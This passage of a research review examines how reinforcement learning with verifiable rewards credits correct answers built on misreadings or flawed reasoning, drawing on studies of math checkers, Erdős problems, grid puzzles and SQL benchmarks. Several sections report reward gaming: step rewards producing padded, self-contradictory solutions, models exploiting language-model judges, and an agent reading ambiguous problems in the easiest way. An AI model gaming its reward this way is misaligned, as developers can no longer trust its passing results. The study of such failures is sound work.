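Only some of these errors are misreadings. A solver who assumes that the triangle is equilateral has added a condition and is working on a narrower problem, but one who forgets to rule out x = 0 has usually read the problem correctly and been careless.

One of their examples is clearly a rewarded misreading. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model treated each of the three operations as a complete application, so it reversed only two applications and stopped at the point's position after the fourth application. But this process returns every point to its original position after two applications, so that was also the starting position. The model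 answered (−7, −1), which is correct.

Changing the number of applications to three or nine would not expose the mistake. The model would undo one application instead of three, or three instead of nine, and undoing any odd number gives the same answer. A process that did not repeat in this way would expose it.

The annotators found flaws in 152 of the model's 403 correct answers, or 38%, counting every type in the table. Stronger models had the problem too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because of this selection. o4-mini's explanations were also so brief that the annotators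 sometimes struggled to assess its method.

To find out where Miracle Steps come from, the researchers made the small model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Across the four benchmarks, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. Sixty-four random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model sometimes remembers an answer and attaches it to a failed derivation, though Mang and colleagues say the link with memorization is only a correlation.

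### Grading solutions with a rubric

Their remedy is to base the reward on a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric that any valid method can satisfy, with points for work such as checking a theorem's conditions or linking one step to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to grade solutions against the rubric, and its grade replaces the score for the final answer. This grader was better at spotting flawed solutions than a general model for scoring steps or a model given only the list of flaw types, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were still flawed.

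With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct answer with approved reasoning rose from 26.7% under answer-only training to 62.6% under rubric training. Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Unverified assumptions, the category that probably overlaps most with misreading, fell less, from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips.

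These results depend heavily on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades for training the grader and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues checked Gemini against human annotators and found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained model. It missed very few flawed solutions but was too strict, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound. The researchers also left solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric out of the counts of each flaw, because a rubric reward could not correct them.

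The human labels show a smaller improvement. After rubric training, 153 of 457 correct answers (33%) had flawed solutions, compared with 38% after answer-only training. In this sample, the share fell mainly because the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of flawed ones hardly changed.

### Programs that optimize the wrong thing

Companies use optimization software to plan things like deliveries and production. Someone first has to write a program that states the problem as variables, constraints and a goal, and language models can now do this. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates programs that fail to run or have no feasible solution from programs that run but do not match the problem, for example because the model misunderstood a constraint. In the paper's test, mismatched programs were the more common failure and were harder to repair. When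 the model reviewed its own work three times, it fixed 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or had no feasible solution, but only 21.4% of the mismatched ones, which produce no error message.

A mismatched program can still return the right value. Suppose a bakery earns $3 per loaf, has an oven that can bake 100 loaves and has enough flour for 120. The greatest possible profit is $300. A program that leaves out the flour limit also returns $300, because the oven limits production to 100 loaves. A program can omit any constraint that does not affect the best solution and still return the right value, so the coincidence rate for omitted constraints may be high even though the answer is a number. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that matching the optimal value, the standard way to grade these tasks, can give credit to a wrong formulation.

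Their system uses a reward model that estimates how faithfully a program represents the problem. If the first program scores poorly, the system searches for a better one, and it can revise the overall strategy or the mathematical formulation as well as the code. On three difficult benchmarks, the program it selected was correct 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. The paper's headline gain of 7.6 points uses a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of several sampled programs is correct. Replacing the trained reward model with a general language model lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so the specialized score seems to help.

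However, Zhou and colleagues trained the reward model on labels that counted a program as faithful if its result matched the known optimum and unfaithful if it did not. A bakery program without the flour limit would therefore go into training as a good example. They also added programs with deliberate errors, but these started from the same labels. A separate test on 100 problems supports their method better, because it compared the formulations with references and included a human audit. The system outperformed the strongest fine-tuned model on both measures.

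### The need for a reference

A judge often needs more than the final answer to recognize a flawed solution. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked how many horses were in a picture. The model missed one horse, invented another and gave the correct total of four.

They collected 30,000 flawed responses with correct answers and tested how many a judge would reject. A judge with 32 billion parameters caught 46% with no reference, 50% with the correct answer and 82% with a full worked solution. A judge seven times larger also caught 82% with the full solution, so the reference mattered more than the size of the judge. The 82% is probably too high, because the test responses were ones that a judge with the full solution had already rejected, and so underrepresented the flaws that such a judge misses. In training, giving the judge only the final answer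 instead of the full solution lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7.

Writing the tests is cheap once a worked solution exists. Yang and colleagues spent $5.35 on checkers for 1,080 problems, or about half a cent each. The solution is harder to obtain. Mang and colleagues discarded problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key, because they could not trust Gemini to write a rubric for them. This removes many of the hardest problems, where a passing answer is most likely to rest on a misreading. Using a worked solution also ties the reward to one interpretation, which is a disadvantage if the question reasonably allows another.

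### Valid solutions that lose marks

Finer-grained scores can penalize a response for differences that don't matter. In one of Yang and colleagues' problems, a gas goes through a cycle of compression, expansion and cooling. The first law of thermodynamics relates the change in the gas's internal energy, ΔU, to the heat it absorbs, Q, and to work, W. Physicists write it in two ways:

ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done by the gas

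ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on the gas

The model used the second form consistently and answered every question correctly. The checker applied the first form, so it gave every work term the wrong sign. Four of the nine tests failed, and the solving reward fell to 0.56. This lowered the response's total reward by 0.18, almost as much as the 0.2 it would have lost if every final answer had been wrong.

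Such cases were a minority. Among responses with a correct answer and a program that ran, the checker gave full marks to 89.7% and no marks to 4.9%. But 19.4% of all responses received a solving reward of zero, nearly always because the program crashed or used variable names the checker did not recognize. A model trained on this reward is therefore partly learning to write code that the checker can run.

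The checker also passed some wrong answers, with a false-positive rate of 15.8%. In one electrical circuit problem, the model's program calculated the bandwidth correctly, but the model gave half that value as its answer. Every test passed because the tests examined only the program. Yang and colleagues kept the final answer in the reward to catch such errors, so their method supplements outcome scoring.

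### Rewarding steps can encourage padding

Scoring steps can also give a model new ways to earn reward without reasoning better. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school math. Their process reward was the share of steps whose numbers matched the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared it with a reward for the final answer and with mixtures of the two.

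| reward | correct answers | valid reasoning | steps above or below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 33% | 56% | 3.0 |
| final answer only | 54% | 40% | 3.6 |
| steps only | 64% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 60% | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports higher step validity. The responses became long and repetitive and often contradicted themselves. The reward compared numbers, so a step could be rewarded without following from the one before it. Giving the final answer a weight of 10% prevented most of these problems but slightly reduced accuracy. The figures in the last two columns come from only 45 questions, so the differences in validity are uncertain, and a larger model might behave differently.

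In one example from the study, the task was to find the perimeter of a rectangle measuring 20 by 15 feet. The model trained on final answers gave the area, 300 square feet, while the model trained on steps correctly gave 70 feet. Because the two answers differ, outcome scoring would also have caught this misreading. The example suggests that step rewards can teach a model to read such questions correctly, but it does not show an advantage on problems where the two answers are the same.

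Yang and colleagues' method might be open to a different kind of gaming, in which a model learns to write a modeling block that matches the reference and then solves the problem some other way. This is part of a wider question about whether written reasoning shows what a model actually did. Running the solving block as a program makes such gaming harder, because the derivation must then behave correctly as well as contain the right words. Perturbation tests are especially useful for this reason. They also judge a program by its outputs, as do the extra test cases that defenders of outcome scoring already accept.

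### Dependence on the scoring model

The modeling reward relies on a language model to extract facts, so extraction errors could affect training. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a much weaker extractor, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They did the same with an alternative design in which a language model grades the whole modeling block from 1 to 5. The table gives the resulting scores on PhysReason.

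| how the modeling block was scored | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| extracted facts, GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 47.9 |
| extracted facts, Qwen3-VL 4B | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| overall grade, GPT-4o-mini | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| overall grade, Qwen3-VL 4B | 40.2 | 44.2 |

The weaker extractor lowered scores by about 2 points, and the weaker grader lowered them by 3 to 4. Listing the facts in a text requires less understanding of physics than grading it, and a fixed formula then calculates the score. Even the worst of these versions beat the strongest method without the new rewards, which scored 32.6 and 37.1.

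The experiment tested a less capable scorer and measured the effect only through final answers. Training lasted three passes over about a thousand problems, with the checkers fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test whether longer training would teach a model to exploit the extractor's mistakes. Mang and colleagues see a related risk in their fixed grader, which may score valid new methods too low as the model being trained improves.

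## The view that the fault lies in the question or the checker

Developers can reward a model for reading a task correctly only if the task has one correct reading. Some apparent misreadings are reasonable readings of a vague question, and others pass only because the checker compares answers badly. On this view, developers should repair the tasks first. Work on database queries gives this view some support. In the disputed cases that Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected, the human-written reference query was wrong more often than the model's.

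### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The best-documented case comes from research mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects in an online database. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a second looks for errors, and a third revises the solution. They repeat this until the second part approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit.

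*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians graded the 212 candidate solutions that Aletheia returned. A team of mostly non-specialists quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

| verdict | solutions | share |
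|---|---|---|
| fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| valid, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The graders called a solution technically correct if its argument held under some interpretation of the question, allowing for minor slips. A "meaningfully correct" solution also had to address the problem they believed Erdős had intended. Both judgments could be disputed. One solution justified a step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four mathematicians accepted this, a fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The slowest part of the project was finding out whether the valid solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

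Of the 63 valid solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Their reasoning was sound, so they are not flawed positives in the usual sense. Some of them solved a misstated problem exactly as it was written, so not all of them are misreadings.

Even occasional misreading can produce such a high share. Suppose an agent takes an unintended reading of 70 of the 700 problems and finds a valid argument for 70% of those, because the unintended version is usually easy. That gives 49 solutions. If it also solves 2% of the other 630 problems, that adds about 13. These rates are invented, but they show that an agent that misread only one problem in ten could produce almost exactly the observed counts. A proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof, and a verifier that adopts the same reading will approve it, so the agent would not need a coincidence like the rectangle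 whose area and perimeter are both 18.

### Missing conventions and a misstated problem

Feng and colleagues trace most of the unintended readings to conventions. Bloom's website explains how it uses certain technical terms, but Aletheia had not received those explanations. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g into a new function of n. Mathematicians use the word for both of these sums:

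additive convolution: the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n

Dirichlet convolution: the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with ab = n

If f and g are 1 for every positive whole number and n is 6, the first sum is 5 and the second is 4. An agent that picks the wrong sum works on a different problem, and it will not discover the mistake by checking its algebra.

In other cases the problem statement was wrong. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. It asks whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colors (an infinite number larger than the number of whole numbers) to give linked points different colors, while every large finite part of it contains many points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem from 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that this was not the intended problem. Erdős had misstated his own question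 in a 1995 paper, and the database had copied it accurately.

The database also gave a stronger version of the question, without the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. Another Google model answered that version with a graph that has more than ℵ₁ points. Neither model misread the problem, because each solved it as posed. Both would have earned full marks under a reward for faithful reading, and only a corrected statement could have directed them to the problem Erdős meant.

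These examples support the case for better tasks, and Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised statements for the 50 problems. But the wording may not be the whole explanation, because the developers warn, in a passage quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the model tends to misinterpret an ambiguous question "in a way that is easiest to answer". They compare this to specification gaming. The Erdős counts alone are not enough to establish this tendency, because if Aletheia had also misread problems as harder ones, it would mostly have failed to solve them, and those misreadings would not appear among the valid solutions.

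*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from a smaller test. It reports two runs of the agent Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems written by academic mathematicians. The runs used different underlying models but received exactly the same text. On the fifth problem, experts judged one run's solution correct and the other's "misinterpreted". So the wording allowed the intended reading, and one version of the agent found it. One problem shows that the model can make a difference, but not how often it does.

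### A vague problem solved twice

Erdős problem 728 shows more directly how a clearer question can help. It concerns factorials, such as 4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, and asks how far a + b can exceed n if

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

Without further conditions this is trivial. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so the two sides are equal however large b is. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such cases, but the statement on the website did not make clear how.

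According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026, by Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and concluded that the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified, and on January 6 Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

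The accepted result keeps both a and b below n by a fixed proportion, which rules out the trivial case. It shows that a + b can then exceed n by an amount that grows like the logarithm of n, for infinitely many choices of a, b and n. The same systems solved the intended problem within two days of their first proof, so they had the mathematical ability but had lacked a clear statement of the problem. People had to supply that statement, and they too were inferring what Erdős meant. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) therefore records the solved problem as a strengthened formulation and calls the original ambiguous.

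### What a proof assistant leaves open

Lean can check proofs of both versions of problem 728, but it cannot determine which version was intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, distinguishes proof checking from "semantic review", which means checking whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics.

Joseph Myers applied the same distinction to the Aletheia results in a chat archived by the Lean community (2026). He wrote that having AI systems formalize their own work could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 technically correct ones, but would do less to show whether those 63 had proved anything interesting. Formal checking would thus remove the most common kind of failure in the study but leave the 50 unintended solutions.

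How often do formal statements fail to match the intended problem? *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. It sorts unfaithful statements by where the error arose:

- translation: the original text is clear, but the formal version gets it wrong
- underspecification: the original text omits a detail that the formal version needs
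- source: the original text is not what its author intended

Contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements, and at least 83% of these were translation errors, so most of these faults came from the encoding and not the original question. However, source errors are probably underrepresented among those fixed, because finding one usually takes knowledge of the field, whereas a Lean expert can spot a translation error by comparing two texts.

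Problem 978 in Bloom's database is an example of underspecification. It originally asked whether a polynomial of degree k has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If 2 to the power k − 2 divides every value, the answer is trivially no. Erdős could expect his readers to ignore such cases, but a statement in Lean has only its literal meaning. Several attempts to formalize the problem led to extra conditions in the database, including one that rules out this case.

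A statement that doesn't match its source isn't always easier to prove. The maintainers audited 100 statements from the library and found at least 14 mismatches. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove, so they could have penalized a model even if its mathematical reasoning was correct. Only three were weaker than intended and could have rewarded a proof of something too easy. Half of the sample consisted of textbook results and simple test statements, so the rates for research problems may differ.

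Solved problems deserve more suspicion than these percentages suggest. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the library, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. This is the same selection effect as in the Aletheia study. Few open problems have short solutions, so a short solution often means the problem is misstated. The maintainers therefore treat each unexpected proof as a test of the statement.

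### Choosing the reading in advance

Later work tries to settle how a problem should be read before giving it to a model. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 Erdős problems open in August 2026 and gave each a fixed statement in Lean. Most statements came from the Formal Conjectures library. They automatically generated statements for 17 problems the library did not cover, and Bloom checked each of these against the original. When a vague problem contained several questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

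A model has to prove the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the fixed versions, so a model cannot redefine a term to make the problem easy. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none.

The low scores partly reflect the selection of especially hard problems, so comparing them with Aletheia's results would not show how much the fixed statements mattered. The fixed statements do remove the model's choice of reading. The people who wrote and reviewed the formal statement are responsible for any remaining mismatch with the original, and the mismatch affects every model equally.

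Problem 741 shows why someone has to make this choice. One part concerns the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define upper and lower densities. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open. "No", "yes" and "unknown" are therefore all defensible answers until someone chooses a definition.

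### Errors in answer checkers

Most RLVR tasks have short answers instead of proofs, and the program that compares those answers can also be at fault. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four widely used mathematics checkers. It took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a final period. Any checker that rejected a rewritten answer had therefore made a mistake, and no human needed to judge the case.

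The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these correct answers. The table shows how the errors depended on the type of answer. Two of the checkers are settings of the same library, math-verify. One reads answers in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The third, derived from DeepSeek's work, tidies up the text of both answers and compares them.

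| what the rewriting involved | checker | correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| spaces and punctuation | math-verify, plain | 50.0% |
| spaces and punctuation | math-verify, LaTeX | 37.2% |
| spaces and punctuation | text comparison | 4.4% |
| sets | math-verify, LaTeX | 37.5% |
| square roots | math-verify, LaTeX | 0.2% |
| square roots | text comparison | 35.1% |
| fractions and decimals | math-verify, plain | 19.1% |
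| fractions and decimals | text comparison | 25.4% |

Trivial formatting (spaces and punctuation) caused 93% of math-verify's errors in its LaTeX setting. Its two settings gave different results on about half of the test cases, so a model's reported accuracy can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely mention.

The fourth checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It could not process 12.7% of the rewritten answers, so it gave no verdict on them, but it accepted all the others. Its weakness was accepting some wrong answers. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all of them if the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. The checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which lets 0.33333 match 1/3 but also lets 10,001 match 10,000.

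Because of that gap, the checker can accept a misreading every time. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers there are from 5,000 to 15,000 inclusive. The correct answer is 10,001, but the checker also accepts 10,000, which a model gets if it overlooks "inclusive" and omits one end. The coincidence rate for this kind of misreading is 1, even though a blind guess would almost never hit such a large number. Requiring an exact match for whole numbers would fix the problem without changing how the model reasons.

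A checker has to determine whether two different expressions mean the same thing. A strict rule rejects some equivalent answers, and a looser one accepts some wrong ones. Replacing the rules with a language model does not solve the problem. Xin cites work in which rule-based checkers failed mainly because they could not parse correct answers, while models acting as judges failed because the model in training learned to exploit them.

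The two kinds of error affect misreadings differently. A checker that rejects answers ending in a period rejects them whether the model read the question correctly or misread it and reached the same answer. Passing answers of both kinds fall in the same proportion, so the share that comes from misreadings stays the same. Accepting wrong answers raises that share whenever it helps misreadings more than correct readings, as in the counting example.

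Xin's rates come from artificial rewritings, so they don't show how often checkers misjudge real responses. Other audits that Xin cites come closer to measuring this. One estimated that checkers reject about 38% of correct answers in real model output, including unreduced fractions such as 12/36 for 1/3. Another found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, accept at least one incorrect fix. Developers also use test suites of this kind in training. Neither figure measures misreadings, since a wrong fix can come from any kind of mistake.

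### Whether models should recover the intended meaning

The main objection to this view is that no task description is complete, yet people usually rely on shared understanding to work out what the writer meant. The example grids in a puzzle always fit more than one rule, but most people settle on the same one. A mathematician who found a two-line solution to a decades-old Erdős problem would suspect that the problem was misstated before announcing a discovery. If a model doesn't look for the intended meaning in the same way, better wording hides a weakness that will reappear with the next carelessly written question.

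There is evidence that models often fail to flag a faulty task. In *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) built 1,600 questions about images of documents that had no proper answer, along with 200 valid questions. Some of the faulty questions contradicted the image, some referred vaguely to one of several items, and others lacked a necessary number. Without any special instruction, GPT-5 detected the problem in 15% of the faulty questions, and the best of the 15 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, detected it in 50%.

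When the prompt told models to check first whether they could complete the task, GPT-5's rate rose to 84% and the highest rate reached 96%. The models could therefore detect most of the faults but did not normally check for them. The instruction also made many models refuse valid questions more often, but a milder version reduced this effect for the models tested.

This result supports the objection, because the models had an ability they failed to use. But it also supports advocates of better tasks, because the improvement came from adding one sentence to the prompt, which is the kind of remedy they propose. The test also differs from the Erdős case because most of its questions had no valid reading, whereas Aletheia's problems usually had an intended reading that the agent could in principle have found, for example by looking up the conventions with its web search.

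Advocates of better tasks can also reply that they don't need a complete specification. A task only has to distinguish the intended reading from other readings a solver is likely to adopt, and failed attempts show which those are. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures already work this way. The method is slower for a training set with many thousands of questions, but the most damaging faults, such as a loose numerical tolerance, affect many questions at once, and a single repair fixes them all.

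The appeal to what people usually understand is also weaker for difficult problems. Erdős himself misstated problem 75, and outside experts had to identify the error. Forum participants had to discuss problem 728 before they agreed on a version. Someone would have to establish the intended meaning before recovering it could be rewarded, and they could then usually write it into the question. The objection is stronger for everyday requests, where the meaning is obvious to most people but no one would bother to spell it out. The FirstProof result is also hard to explain if the question is entirely to blame, because one run of Aletheia misinterpreted the same text that another run understood.

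## How often correct results rest on a misreading

In the Aletheia study, 79% of the valid solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. In school mathematics with numerical answers, the equivalent share is probably well under 1%. Few studies count rewarded misreadings directly. Most count something similar, such as queries that fail on a second database or correct verdicts with poor explanations, so each rate below needs a note on what it counts.

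### Unintended rules in grid puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, since revised) comes closest to directly measuring how often correct results rest on a misreading. It uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". ConceptARC is similar to ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but easier. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts as correct.

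The researchers asked three models for the rule as well as the grid, then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. A rule could be the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted all the examples, or an incorrect one that did not.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colored cells and the output is the color in the middle. The models received the colors as numbers from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the correct output. For a row such as 2, 5, 8, both the intended rule and Claude's would give 5. For 5, 2, 8, the intended answer would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5.

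The table shows the results when models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code. The human participants, recruited for an earlier study, saw the puzzles as images.

| solver | correct outputs | correct outputs with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| people | 73.0% | about 7% |

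Roughly 98 of o3's 363 correct grids rested on a misreading. On accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people. If a solver also had to state the intended rule, o3's score would fall to 55% at most.

The human score on that stricter measure is less certain because the earlier study collected rules only for correct outputs, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People would score 68% if all of these were the intended rules and 54%, about the same as o3, if none were. The gap between people and models is therefore likely but not certain.

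The classification seems fairly reliable. One team member classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. Four annotators also independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The output grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined, so the models plausibly used the rules they stated, though this doesn't prove it.

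It is harder to say whether these cases are misreadings. Beger and colleagues stress that they do not consider an unintended rule incorrect. Solvers are never told the puzzle's rule, so one who finds another rule that fits every example has arguably solved the puzzle as posed. An incorrect rule is a clearer misreading because it conflicts with the examples. The 27% includes both kinds of rule, so it is best treated as an upper estimate of strict misreadings.

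The comparison with people may also be unfair to the models, because a person looking at colored squares can't sort them by code number. People given the puzzles as text might take the same shortcuts, but no one has tested this. The study still weakens developers' claim that high scores on the text version are evidence of humanlike abstraction.

The same model can find the intended rule on one attempt at a puzzle and an unintended one on the next. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall rates hardly changed, but a given model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

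With images instead of text, outcome scoring underestimated o3's understanding rather than overestimating it. Only 29.2% of its grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones, so it often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid.

All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test newer ones. More recent measurements exist, but they cover other tasks.

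### Database queries that match by accident

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes another accidental match, in which a query omitted DISTINCT, the instruction to remove duplicates, but passed because the test database contained no duplicates.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with real models. The researchers ran four models specialized for SQL on 508 questions from a reworded part of Spider, three times each. Of the 6,096 answers, 5,211 matched the reference query on the database that comes with the benchmark. But 521 of those matching answers, or 10%, failed on a larger test suite that adds 24 to 59 databases for each subject area. The best model had such false matches on 3.4% of all questions and the worst on 11.0%.

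Most of these failures were not the model's fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed all 521 and assigned a cause to each.

| cause of the mismatch | answers | share |
|---|---|---|
| the question does not settle the point on which the queries differ | 195 | 37.4% |
| the model's query answers the question wrongly | 136 | 26.1% |
| the reference query is probably wrong | 107 | 20.5% |
| the extra databases contain unrealistic data | 83 | 15.9% |

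By this count, only 136 of the 5,211 answers that passed on the original database, or 2.6%, were wrong. The most common mistakes were filtering on the wrong entity, which is a misread condition, and grouping people by name instead of by a unique identifier, which may just be careless programming. As in the sample that Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected, the fault was more often in the benchmark than in the model's answer.

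The labels are less reliable than the totals. In 92.9% of cases, two separate passes by the AI reviewer agreed on whether the model was wrong, but this consistency doesn't show that the reviewer was accurate. Human experts checked only the faulty-reference label. They confirmed a fault in 54.8% of the flagged questions and found one in 20.0% of the unflagged control questions.

The 2.6% also leaves out wrong answers that pass the whole test suite. Without seeing the reference queries, two SQL experts examined every distinct answer that two of the models gave in one run. Of the answers the suite had accepted, they judged 17.7% to be wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. Testing on more databases can't expose a mistake that is also in the reference query. For example, one question asks for the weight of the youngest dog, but the reference query looks up the youngest pet of any kind.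 A model that also overlooks the word "dog" will match the reference on every possible database, while a model that reads the question correctly matches it on the original database but fails on the extra ones.

Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. These defects probably explain some of the wrong answers that pass the suite, though the experts' figure covers every kind of error.

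Rates are higher on harder benchmarks. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had a language model write a second database for each question, and counted a query as correct only if it matched the reference on both databases. The table shows the share of queries that passed on the first database but failed on the second, calculated from their results. The ranges reflect the different language models used to write the second databases.

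| benchmark | text-to-SQL system | correct on the original database | passing queries that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | five systems | 67–72% | 8–13% |
| Spider 2.0 | GPT 5.4 | 40% | 26–35% |
| Spider 2.0 | OmniSQL | 13% | 24–41% |

On BIRD, 10% to 12% of OmniSQL's passing queries failed on the second database. On Spider 2.0, which uses larger business databases, the share was two to four times as high. This fits the earlier argument that a pass is weaker evidence when a model seldom succeeds by reading the task correctly. The Spider 2.0 numbers are small, though. GPT 5.4 passed 54 of the 135 problems, and between 14 and 19 of those 54 queries then failed on the second database. OmniSQL passed only 17 problems.

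In these figures, every mismatch with the reference query counts as a model failure, even if the reference is faulty or the question is ambiguous. If only about a quarter of the mismatches were real errors, as in the Spider audit, GPT 5.4's share would drop to between 6% and 9%. No one has audited Spider 2.0 in this way.

### Mathematics compared with judging pairs of answers

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same general approach to study models that solve math problems, which have many possible answers, and models that judge which of two responses is better, which has only two. Developers use such judges to supply rewards when no answer key exists, for example when training a model to write well.

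For mathematics, the researchers used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution. They describe the probability of a mismatch between answer and reasoning as extremely low for every model. For judging, they used pairs of responses for which human annotators had recorded a preference and their reasons. They counted a model's critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human reasons.

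| judge | correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters | 44.2% |

In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical mistakes.

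Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers, since a judge choosing between two responses at random is right half the time. The formula for the share of passing answers can be used to estimate how many critiques were flawed overall. If a sound critique always leads to the right verdict and a flawed one does so half the time, Gemini's 26.1% would mean that about 41% of all its critiques were flawed, and RM-R1's 44.2% that about 61% were. The first assumption is close to what the study found, since wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques, but the second is only a guess.

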